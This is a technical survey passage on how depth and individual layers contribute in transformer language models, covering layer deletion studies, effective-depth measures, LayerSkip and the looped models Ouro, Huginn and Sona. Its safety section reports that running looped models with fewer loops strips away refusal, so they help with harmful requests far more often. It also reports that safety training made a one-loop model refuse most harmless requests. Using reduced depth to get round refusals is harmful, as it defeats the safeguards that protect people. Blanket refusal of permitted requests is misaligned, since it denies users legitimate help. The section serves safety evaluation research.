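In 2023, Belrose and colleagues deleted single layers from a transformer and found that only the first was crucial, while deleting any other barely raised perplexity. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, repeated the experiment on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, using a million tokens of varied text. They also swapped each layer with its neighbour, which keeps all the weights and changes only the order of the layers.

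Most of these changes reduced prediction accuracy only slightly. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy without healing. In the middle layers, swapping neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting a layer, so neighbouring layers there can evidently perform much of their function in either order.

The ends of the network were much more fragile. Deleting or moving the first layer made the model spread its predictions thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, especially in Pythia, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions mostly unchanged. GPT-2 may be more robust because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, or because its layers are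 smaller. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

From these results and several further measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that models work in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Predictions fail without the first layer; early attention favours the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of the text's meaning | Logit lens predictions make little progress towards the final ones |
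| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | From about the midpoint, logit lens predictions approach the final ones, and neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features and tokens that no longer fit | In the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and MLP outputs are largest |

The functions in the middle column are inferences. For feature engineering, the positive evidence comes mainly from earlier studies, including one by Lad's coauthors Gurnee and Tegmark, in which classifiers extracted places and dates from a model's layers. The logit lens shows only that no prediction is readable yet, and readout mismatch could produce the same result. Lad and colleagues identified the promoting and suppressing neurons by calculating from their weights how each neuron's output would change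 the logits. In one test, a classifier that combined several of these neurons predicted whether the next token was the suffix "-ing" better than any single-neuron classifier. This is consistent with many neurons contributing to the prediction of a token, but it doesn't show that the model combines them as the classifier did.

Csordás and colleagues question the attention measurement too. Later layers may attend less to the previous five tokens because they draw on more distant context, or because they spread their attention over more tokens. Lad and colleagues themselves describe the boundaries as fuzzy and the stages as averages that individual tokens need not follow. Their deletions and swaps establish that changing the first and last layers harms the model more than changing the middle ones, but the four functions they propose for the stages remain a hypothesis.

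### The change halfway through the network

Csordás and colleagues examined the middle of the network more closely, mostly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They first divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the residual stream it received. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, most steeply for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

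The direction of the layers' outputs changed at about the same depth. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half produced outputs that pointed against the residual stream and so cancelled part of it. In the second half, the outputs mostly pointed the same way as the stream and strengthened what was already there.

To test whether later layers depend on earlier ones, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once normally and once without layer s. For every later layer l, they calculated

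change(s, l) = ‖f_l(x(l)) − f_l(x̄(l))‖ / ‖f_l(x(l))‖

Here f_l is the output of layer l, x(l) is its normal input, and x̄(l) is its input when layer s is skipped. A value of 0 means skipping layer s did not change layer l's output, and a value of 1 means the change was as large as the normal output. The reported value is the maximum over all tokens and prompts, so a dependence that matters only occasionally still shows up.

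Skipping a layer in the first half changed the outputs of many later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Both changed the model's output probabilities by about the same amount. The late layers therefore matter for predicting the current token, but they seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another.

In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a random position in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after that position. For most layers in the model's second half, this had almost no effect. They conclude that these layers refine the current prediction and do not compute intermediate results for later use.

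Some of this decline is inevitable. A layer's output at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in a higher layer, so in this test the top layer can't affect later tokens at all, and the layers just below it can do so only through the few layers above them. But this limit tightens gradually with depth, so the architecture alone can't explain why the measured influence fell around the middle, where some 40 layers still lay above.

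The test also kept the text fixed. When a model writes its own answer, skipping a late layer can change a token, which changes the input for every token after it. A small effect on later tokens in a fixed text is therefore consistent with the large losses on GSM8K when a single layer is removed.

These results come from only ten GSM8K problems, although Csordás and colleagues found much the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and in the instruction-tuned 70B model. The pattern was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, early layers hardly built on each other's results from previous tokens, and the model began to combine that information only around layer 40. A single layer then passed on much of what the earlier ones had computed.

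### How much of the depth counts as effective

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to put a number on where the change happens. They used three markers. The first is the layer where outputs switch from cancelling the residual stream to strengthening it. The other two use the logit lens: the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the five top-ranked tokens overlap with the final five by more than 30%. These are the positions on GSM8K, as a share of the model's layers:

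| Model | Layers | Outputs start to strengthen the stream | KL divergence has halved | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the effective share of the network stays about the same as models grow, so a larger model also has more ineffective layers. The table supports the weaker claim that none of the markers moves steadily earlier in larger models. The markers give different endpoints for the effective part. In Qwen2.5-32B, about a quarter of the network lies beyond the first marker, but only 6% lies beyond the third. The two logit lens markers also depend on how well the final readout can decode each layer.

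The markers can also be erratic. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the KL marker was at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24. The model seems unlikely to have finished its useful work on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems at layer 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

### Multihop questions and harder problems

If a model solves a problem in steps within a single run, each step needs the result of the previous one, so it must happen in a later layer. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the model could first retrieve France and then Paris. Questions with more steps, or hops, should then use the later layers more.

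Csordás and colleagues tested whether models work through the steps of a problem in order across their layers. They replaced one token's vector at a chosen layer with an average vector and measured how much the answer changed. If erasing a number no longer affects the answer after layer 40, then the layers above 40 no longer use information from that position. In a simple arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the Llama models. If the models had worked through the steps in order, the numbers used in later steps should have mattered for longer than the earlier ones. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but erasing tokens in the second half of the layers again had little effect.

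For a more systematic test, they defined a depth score:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by effect. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is 2, and if all four layers had equal effects it would be 2.5. Csordás and colleagues calculated it for 20 questions at each number of hops in MQuAKE and 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The score did not rise with either.

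The evidence against step-by-step work is limited because the score counts only effects on later tokens, so it would miss extra work that late layers do for the token being predicted. A harder MATH problem may also need a longer written solution without needing more steps for any one token. Hu and colleagues' results fit this possibility. Their markers fell at broadly similar depths on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, and models trained to write long chains of reasoning showed no consistent shift towards later layers. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models improve by reasoning over more text, without deeper computation for each token.

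Whether a model uses later layers for later steps of a calculation seems to depend more on its training than on its architecture. Csordás and colleagues found this pattern in small models trained from scratch on arithmetic, but fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic changed little. They studied only a few examples by hand. Still, the contrast suggests that a transformer can learn to spread a calculation over its depth, even if general training on text does not usually lead to this.

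Extra layers still seem to help. Across 132 base models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks, even after accounting for width. Their comparison of a shallow and a deep Qwen model suggests that the deeper one does similar work in smaller steps.

### How a growing residual stream weakens later layers

The growth of the residual stream makes Block Influence hard to interpret, and it may also explain part of the difference between early and late layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that if every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the 65th layer needs an output of length about 8 to overwrite the sum of the first 64. Models could learn to produce such outputs, but most training methods penalize large weights. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives similar growth for standard transformers,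 with the variance of the stream rising in proportion to the number of layers.

As the stream grows, a layer also becomes less sensitive to any single layer below it. Most models normalize the stream's vector before each layer uses it, so the layer responds mainly to the vector's direction. If the stream is the sum of k equal contributions at right angles, removing one turns it by an angle whose sine is 1/√k. That angle is 30 degrees with four contributions and about 7 degrees with 64, so a layer high in the network receives nearly the same input whichever single earlier layer is missing.

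This dilution could produce some of the independence that Csordás and colleagues measured in late layers, but it can't easily produce all of it. Skipping an early layer changed the outputs of much later layers, where dilution should be strongest, presumably because the change grew through the layers in between. Dilution also increases smoothly with depth, while the measured drop in dependence was sharp.

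Researchers call the stronger version of this idea the "curse of depth", a term from a 2025 paper by Sun and colleagues. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) restates the argument that the deep layers of a very deep model approach identity mappings, so their output is almost the same as their input. The proof assumes that the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth. In the simple case above, the variance grows only linearly, so adding layers alone does not produce the full curse.

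Experiments support a milder version of the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* compares models of the same width and different depths, and reports that the deeper models had more variance at the last layer and that their layers were less effective. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers. With the standard placement of normalization, the loss stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, although the latter result comes from a single run. Most open models have far fewer than 256 layers, so for them the curse would mean diminishing returns rather than layers that do nothing.

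One proposed remedy divides the normalized input to layer l by √l, to slow the growth:

scaled input(l) = LayerNorm(x(l)) / √l

In *LayerRoPE*'s tests, models with this change degraded beyond 96 layers. Another approach starts training with a shallow model and adds layers along the way. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), 360-million-parameter models grown this way mostly had higher depth scores than an ordinary model, which is further evidence that training influences how much a model uses its later layers.

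### Why similar layers are not necessarily idle

Because the residual stream carries everything forward, its state after one layer always resembles its state after the next. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) shows why this similarity is not evidence that layers are wasted.

They compared the residual stream at every pair of layers, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, and combined the results into one number, which they call effective depth. It equals L, the number of layers, if the states at different layers are completely unrelated, and 1 if they are all identical. This is a different quantity from the one Hu and colleagues measured.

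Suppose that every layer adds something entirely new, at right angles to everything before it. The stream after layer m still contains everything that was there after an earlier layer l, and the similarity of the two states is l/m. For layers 40 and 80, it is 0.5. For layers 79 and 80, it is almost 0.99. Combining all the pairs gives

effective depth = 2L / (L + 1)

Effective depth is always less than 2. If no layer repeated another, it would be 1.94 for a 32-layer model and 1.98 for an 80-layer model. A value near 2 therefore can't mean that the model uses only two layers.

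Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 models. Those with at least 7 billion parameters had effective depths between 1.15 and 2.30, although they had 32 to 64 layers. Versions with random weights gave similar values, so most of the effect comes from adding each layer's output to a shared stream rather than from what the models learned. Fifteen of the 16 models fell roughly 20% to 44% below the formula's value, mainly because different layers' outputs resembled one another.

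Even when two layers' outputs point the same way, the model may need both. For example, if each layer raises the right answer's logit by 0.3 and the answer needs 0.5 to win, neither layer is enough alone. Gahtan and colleagues also tried choosing which layers to delete by each layer's influence on the number, but this worked worse than Block Influence. They recommend the number for comparing whole models, not for counting unused layers.

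### Why single removals do not add up

A table of single-layer results looks like a list of each layer's contribution, and adding up the entries seems a natural way to predict the effect of removing several layers. But the answer depends on how the layers work together. Suppose that losing a certain ability costs 10 points and that two layers are involved:

| How the two layers work | Cost of removing the first | Cost of removing the second | Cost of removing both |
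|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes half, separately | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Both are needed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The second misfires without the first | 10 | 4 | 4 |

In the first row only, the damage from removing both layers equals the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. In the second, neither layer seems to matter when removed alone. In the third, adding the damage from the two single removals counts the same loss twice. In the last, removing both layers does less damage than removing the first alone, because the second no longer adds a harmful output.

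In real models, the damage from removing layers together can be larger or smaller than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. It was larger when Su and colleagues removed neighbouring layers without repair. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, found that it was smaller in Accordion, a 24-layer model that can run each of its layers 7 to 18 a second time. They left the first pass intact, removed only what the second pass adds to the residual stream, and measured the increase in next-token loss in millinats (thousandths of a nat) per token.

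| Second-pass outputs removed | Sum of separate costs | Cost of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 7, 8 and 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 |
| Layers 10, 11 and 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 |
| Layers 13, 14 and 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 |
| Layers 7, 11 and 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 |
| Layers 8, 12 and 16 | 15.27 | 15.81 |

Removing layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time did 7.94, 9.07 and 7.64 millinats of damage, respectively. Removing all three together did less damage than removing layer 8 alone, as in the last row of the invented example. Removing more also did less damage within layer 8. Removing only its expert networks, which replace the MLP in this model, did 10.23 millinats of damage, while removing its attention as well did 9.07.

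Skipping all the layers in a spaced group together did almost exactly as much harm as the sum of skipping each one alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that the spaced and neighbouring groups contain different layers, so this comparison doesn't show that only neighbouring layers interact. Layers 9 and 10 are neighbours, and the harm from skipping them also nearly added up (a total of 14.91 separately and 14.45 together).

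Training might explain some of the shortfall. Accordion was trained to run with no second passes, or with the first 3, 6, 9 or all 12 of them. Removing all 12 therefore returns it to a mode it was trained in, and worsens its predictions by 13.38 millinats, while the effects of removing each one separately add up to about 53. Removing only layer 8's second pass creates a combination that was not used in training. But that can't be the whole explanation, because removing only the second passes of layers 7 to 9 also creates an untrained combination. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a joint effect smaller than the sum does not prove that other layers compensate. Showing that would require measuring how the later layers respond to the removal.

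### The part that two layers produce only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate the interaction between layers in the residual stream itself. Let h be the vector entering layer i, and let layer j be the next one. F(i, j) is the vector after both have run, and F(i) and F(j) are the vectors after only one of them has. The joint part is

U = F(i, j) − F(i) − F(j) + h

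Mathematicians call this inclusion-exclusion. It starts with the combined result, subtracts what each layer produces alone and adds back h, which the subtraction has removed once too often. Writing out the terms leaves

U = f_j(h + f_i(h)) − f_j(h)

U is the change in layer j's output caused by running layer i first. If layer j adds 3 in some direction when layer i runs first and 1 when layer i is skipped, U is 2 in that direction. If U is zero, running layer i first doesn't change layer j's output. For larger groups, Kim and Lim add and subtract the results for every possible subset (64 for a group of six), which leaves only the effect that requires the whole group.

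They calculated U for groups of two to six adjacent layers in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, whose developers have published checkpoints from different stages of training. To compare checkpoints, they divided the length of U by the length of the last layer's actual output. This ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a percentage of that output.

| Model | Pairs, first → final checkpoint | Groups of six, first → final checkpoint |
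|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The joint part grew during training in every model and for every group size. In Pythia-1.4B, it stayed near its starting level for about the first 2 billion tokens. Layers in a trained model therefore depend on one another far more than layers with random weights do, although late layers depend on each other less than early ones. In Pythia-410M, the strongest interactions formed in the early layers, just above the bottom of the network.

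U can grow without any growth in useful cooperation. Kim and Lim calculate U by running layers on inputs that the layers never received in training, and a layer's output may change because the unfamiliar input disrupts it. This disruption is probably greater in a trained layer than in a random one.

They also tested whether the joint part matters by subtracting it from the residual stream and running the rest of the model. For a pair, this leaves h + f_i(h) + f_j(h), as if the two layers had run in parallel on the same input. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Subtracting the joint part did more damage than subtracting the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size. In Pythia-6.9B, subtracting it for groups of three multiplied perplexity by 809, while the random vector only doubled it. The difference was much smaller in Amber-7B, where the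 factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

The result shows that later layers rely on the joint part, but a random vector is a weak control because models tend to be less sensitive to random directions than to those their layers use. A stricter test would remove an equally long piece of the last layer's output that does not depend on the other layers. That would show whether the joint part matters more than the rest or just as much.

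### Necessary layers and dispensable layers

A layer can be necessary for an ability without containing it. The first layer is the clearest example. Without it, GPT-2 and Pythia fail at practically everything, because it prepares the input that the other layers need, not because grammar, history and arithmetic are all in that layer. A middle layer can be necessary because it brings two numbers to the position where a later layer adds them, and a layer near the end can be necessary because it prepares the vector for the readout.

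Checking whether the damage is specific helps narrow down its cause. If removing a layer harms answers to chemistry questions but not history questions, a general failure is unlikely. This doesn't show that the layer stores chemistry knowledge, because it might only pass on information that chemistry questions need.

A dispensable layer is just as hard to interpret, because another layer may compensate for its removal or already perform the same function. Removing layers one at a time can't reveal either case. An 80-layer model has 3,160 possible pairs and 82,160 groups of three, so researchers can test only a small share of the larger groups on a full set of benchmarks.

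Measuring dependence doesn't solve the problem either, since a layer can be important on its own. In Pythia-1B, Kim and Lim found the weakest interaction between layers 1 and 2 and the strongest between layers 13 and 14. Yet removing layers 1 and 2 raised perplexity from 30 to 233, while removing layers 13 and 14 raised it only to 91.

Localization is a stronger claim than necessity or dependence. Supporting it requires showing that removing the chosen layers harms the ability much more than other abilities, that no remaining layers can replace them, and that the damage doesn't come only from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Some abilities may fail this test for any single layer. If an answer depends on what layer j computes from layer i's output, removing either layer destroys the answer, but neither contains the ability by itself.

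## Models trained to run at several depths

Most models in the earlier experiments were trained only at full depth, so readout mismatch could explain some of their poor scores at shallow depths. Developers can reduce this problem by training a model to answer at several depths. If such a model still fails with half its layers, that is better evidence that the task needs more computation.

### Dropping layers during training

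Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, changed the training of Llama 2 models in two ways. The first change, layer dropout, skips layers at random:

x(l+1) = x(l) + M · f(x(l))

M is 0 with probability p(l) and 1 otherwise, and each training example gets its own draw. When they continued the training of an existing model, they made the probability rise with depth:

p(l) = p_max · (2^(l/(L−1)) − 1)

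The probability of dropping a layer rises from 0 at the bottom layer to p_max at the top. For the 32-layer Llama2-7B, p_max is 0.1, so a layer near the middle drops out about 4% of the time, and each example skips only 1.4 layers on average.

The other change is an early-exit loss. During training, the model's single readout also makes predictions from intermediate layers, and the total loss is a weighted sum:

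total loss = Σ w(l) · loss after layer l

The weights add up to 1 and grow roughly with the square of the depth, because later layers have an easier task. In Llama2-7B, only every eighth layer took part in each training step, in rotation. Including every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate.

Elhoushi and colleagues trained Llama2-7B in this way on 52 billion tokens, then compared it with the original at full depth and after layer 16:

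| Test | Original, layer 32 | LayerSkip, layer 32 | Original, layer 16 | LayerSkip, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1,900 | 8.1 |
| BoolQ | 77.4% | 77.8% | 62.2% | 75.7% |
| HellaSwag | 57.0% | 56.6% | 31.5% | 43.8% |
| MMLU | 46.0% | 43.1% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| TriviaQA (written answers) | 58.5% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 11.8% |
| Python problems (MBPP) | 21.0% | 22.4% | 0% | 7.2% |
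| GSM8K | 14.3% | 12.2% | 0% | 2.1% |

LayerSkip training lowered the half-depth loss on Wikipedia from 7.6 to 2.1 nats, which closes about 90% of the gap to the full model. Written answers recovered far less, regaining a fifth of the full-depth score on TriviaQA and about a seventh on GSM8K. After 20 layers, the original model continued "The capital of Egypt is" by repeating "Egyptian". The LayerSkip model wrote that it is "a big city with a large number of tourist attractions" and continued for two fluent paragraphs without naming Cairo.

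A narrow task can need much less depth. Elhoushi and colleagues fine-tuned a 24-layer model to turn requests to a digital assistant into a structured format. When stopped after layer 12, the model produced no exact matches with ordinary training but got 77% right with LayerSkip. LayerSkip lowered accuracy at the last layer by three points.

These scores show what 16 or 12 layers can learn to do when they share their weights with a deeper model. The extra training also changed the lower layers, much as healing changes a model after deletion, so we can't use the scores to locate an ability in the original model.

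### Ouro and the loss after every loop

Looped models suit this kind of training, since the same block runs at every depth. The best-documented example is Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. One version has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the other has 2.6 billion in 48. The whole stack runs four times, so the smaller model runs 96 layers for each token.

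After every loop, the readout makes a prediction and a small component called the exit gate estimates the probability λ(t) of stopping there. The probability of stopping first at loop t is

p(t) = λ(t) · (1 − λ(1)) · … · (1 − λ(t−1))

and the last loop takes whatever remains. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 for the first three loops, the four stopping probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The training loss for a token weights the four predictions accordingly:

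loss = Σ p(t) · loss(t) − β · H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when all four are equal. Without this term, the gate would tend to put all its weight on the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so they would gain weight, get more training and improve further, while the early loops would get hardly any.

Zhu and colleagues tested the base models at one to eight loops. These are the scores in percent:

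| Base model and test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 41 | 60 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 66 | 65 | 64 |
| 1.4B, ARC-Challenge | 38 | 55 | 59 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 59 | 58 |
| 1.4B, CommonsenseQA | 45 | 68 | 74 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 74 | 74 |
| 1.4B, HellaSwag | 55 | 71 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 73 | 72 | 72 |
| 1.4B, WinoGrande (two options) | 57 | 67 | 71 | 72 | 70 | 71 | 70 | 69 |
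| 2.6B, MMLU | 52 | 68 | 74 | 75 | 74 | 74 | 73 | 72 |

They also fine-tuned both models to write out long reasoning. The resulting Thinking models took harder tests, most of them in mathematics:

| Thinking model and test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, OlympiadBench | 2 | 60 | 71 | 72 | 72 | 69 | 69 | 67 |
| 1.4B, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 2 | 33 | 45 | 47 | 49 | 46 | 45 | 43 |
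| 1.4B, AIME 2025 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 46 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 38 |
| 2.6B, OlympiadBench | 19 | 69 | 76 | 76 | 72 | 69 | 58 | 39 |
| 2.6B, AIME 2024 | 3 | 52 | 70 | 65 | 57 | 56 | 50 | 39 |
| 2.6B, AIME 2025 | 2 | 41 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 46 | 38 | 24 |

The second loop brings most of the improvement in both groups, and scores level off around the third or fourth. Beyond four loops, the base models decline slowly, while the larger Thinking model loses about half its mathematics score by the eighth. That model scores highest on AIME 2024 at three loops, but its lead over four loops is too small to mean much, at fewer than two of 30 problems.

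Zhu and colleagues describe running Ouro for five to eight loops as extrapolation. The term is slightly too strong, because Ouro was trained with eight loops for the first 3 trillion of its 7.7 trillion tokens. The developers switched to four after training became unstable.

The Thinking models fail almost completely at one loop, but their tests are hard and require long answers. A score of 2% on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test, is far below chance, so the model must often have failed to produce a usable answer. Scores are higher on easier problems. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) gave the 1.4B Thinking model 120 GSM8K problems. It solved 31% with one loop, 69% with two and 78% with four.

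All of Ouro's weights run in the first loop, but the smaller base model scores 26 points lower on MMLU after one loop than after four. A model can therefore do worse on a test of knowledge without losing any of the weights that store knowledge. Experiments with small models trained from scratch support this. Zhu and colleagues trained looped and unlooped models to memorize invented biographies, and both stored about 2 bits per parameter. On nested arithmetic with up to 24 operations, a three-layer model scored 11% when it ran once and 92% when it ran four times. A model with 12 separate layers, which does as much computation as those four runs, scored 35%. Looping apparently helps a model combine what it has stored, without letting it store more.

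Stopping every token after two loops also leaves later tokens with only shallow states to draw on, because each loop attends to what earlier tokens produced in the same loop. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B so that a new token could start directly at the third loop. When all tokens had only the first two loops, the model solved 75% of GSM8K. When each new token had only the last two loops but the tokens before it had all four, it solved 85%, close to its full-depth score of 87%. Much of the loss from a shallow run on GSM8K can therefore come from the shallow context, at least in a model trained to skip the early loops.

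### Safety at different numbers of loops

Zhu and colleagues also gave Ouro 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. By this measure, both model sizes became safer as the number of loops rose, and they kept improving from five to eight loops even though their task scores fell over that range. With four loops, one Thinking model received the worst rating on three responses (0.9%) and the other on one (0.3%).

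Some of the improvement beyond four loops might come from the model losing ability, because a judge would probably rate a confused answer as less harmful. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in the base models, which lost only two or three points on MMLU between four and eight loops. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra loops help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since its vectors for the two kinds of prompt move further apart.

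Azizi and colleagues found that the distinction is already readable after one loop. They trained a linear classifier on the vectors of Ouro-1.4B and measured how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. The figure was 96% after one loop and 98% after four. What changed much more was the model's behaviour, as these results for the 1.4B Thinking model show:

| Loops | GSM8K | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests given real help |
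|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 30.6% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 70.5% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 85.7% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 77.5% | 87.3% | 3.8% |

At two loops, the model keeps 89% of its GSM8K accuracy but helps with harmful requests five times as often. The row for one loop is less reliable because Azizi and colleagues left incoherent answers out of the safety scores, which removed more than half of the answers at that depth. Across three Ouro models, refusal weakened much faster than the readable distinction between prompts, but it weakened clearly faster than mathematical ability in only one.

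Training can largely fix this. When Azizi and colleagues applied standard safety training, the model at one loop became safe mainly by refusing nearly everything, including 86.5% of harmless requests. Its refusal rate was only 12 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Choosing the number of loops at random during the same training raised the difference to 40 points. In Huginn, another looped model, training at random depths kept the rate of harmful help at or below 4% at every depth from 1 to 32 loops, compared with up to 19% after standard training. Accuracy at full depth did not fall.

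Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* that harmful responses to plain requests become rarer as a model runs more loops, but responses to adversarial prompts can become more harmful. A safety test at one depth is therefore weak evidence of how safe the same model is at another.

### Huginn and randomly chosen loop counts

Huginn's training method differed from Ouro's. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained the 3.5-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens. It has two input layers, a repeating block of four layers, and two output layers. The number of loops varied randomly during training and averaged 32, so the output layers had to work with vectors from many depths.

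Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Huginn on general instructions and tested it on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems:

| Loops | Layers run in total | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 26.7% |
| 16 | 68 | 38.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 39.1% |
| 64 | 260 | 39.7% |

Increasing Huginn's loops from 8 to 16 adds 11.5 points, and increasing them from 16 to 64 adds another 1.5, or about 20 problems. Unlike Ouro, Huginn does not get worse at twice its usual training depth.

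Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, attribute the plateau to Huginn's internal vector settling towards a fixed state. They found that the change each loop makes to the vector, relative to the vector's length, shrinks from 92% in the early loops to below 3% after 16 loops and about 2% at the end. A small disturbance also fades by about 11% per loop. The last 16 loops therefore change the vector very little, and leaving them out raises the next-token loss by only 0.002 nats.

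The extra loops don't replace written reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on GSM8K without written reasoning, and accuracy rose only from 3.1% at 4 loops to 4.9% at 32. The paper lists two scores with written reasoning, 24.9% and 38.1%.

### Separating the causes of a loss gap

Neither Ouro's nor Huginn's curve shows how much of the damage at shallow depth comes from missing computation and how much from readout mismatch. Dau and colleagues designed a set of tests, the Depth Control Protocol, to separate such causes. They tried the protocol mainly on their own model, Sona, which has 543 million parameters and is undertrained by current standards.

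Sona has 16 ordinary layers followed by two blocks, here called A and B. Each block runs four times, which makes eight block runs, and the model trained only at this full depth. The score is the next-token loss on worked solutions to 200 mathematics problems. The protocol has four controls:

- *Prefix* keeps the first k block runs and applies the readout, as an early exit would.
- *Repeat* keeps the first k runs, then repeats the last of them until there have been eight in total.
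- *Suffix* keeps only the last k runs.
- *Temperature* rescales the logits at each depth to make the probabilities as accurate as possible.

With one block run instead of eight, Sona's loss rises by 1.4251 nats. Dau and colleagues divide this gap by moving from the shortest run to the full model in three steps:

| Block runs | Loss in nats | Improvement | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first run of A | 2.64 | – | – |
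| The first run of A, eight times | 1.96 | 0.683 | 47.9% |
| All four runs of A, with the fourth repeated to make eight | 2.00 | −0.039 | −2.8% |
| Four runs of A, then four of B | 1.22 | 0.781 | 54.8% |

They attribute the 47.9% to the number of block runs, the −2.8% to distinct computation within a block, and the 54.8% to combining the two blocks. The −2.8% is effectively zero; it was +0.5% at a second checkpoint and −0.1% at a third. They conclude that ordinary truncation overstates the value of depth in Sona by about a factor of two.

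That conclusion depends on what counts as depth. Each repetition of A takes the previous output as its input, so eight repetitions are eight consecutive steps of computation. Some of the 47.9% could come from useful computation in those steps, and some from giving the readout a more familiar vector. The repeat control doesn't separate these two effects. The −2.8% does show that Sona gains nothing from the signals that distinguish the first run of A from the second, third and fourth. The 54.8% is easier to interpret, because block B has its own weights and an exit after block A never uses them.

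The suffix control gives further evidence that the number of runs doesn't determine the loss. Keeping the last two runs gave a loss of 1.94 nats, but keeping the last four gave 2.36.

### What a temperature can correct

The temperature control turns part of the readout mismatch into a number. It divides every logit z(v) by a constant T before the softmax:

p(v) = softmax( z(v) / T )

Raising T above 1 makes the model less confident, and lowering it below 1 does the opposite. Dau and colleagues chose the best T for each depth on separate text. The best T was between 1.43 and 1.48 after one, two or four block runs, and 0.91 after all eight. The truncated model was therefore much too confident, by about the same amount at each shallow depth they tested.

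Using the best temperature at each end shrinks the gap from 1.43 to 1.06 nats, a reduction of 25.6%. This share overlaps the other three, which already add up to the whole gap, because it measures the same gap in another way. Readout mismatch accounts for at least this much of the gap, since a single constant can correct only overconfidence or underconfidence.

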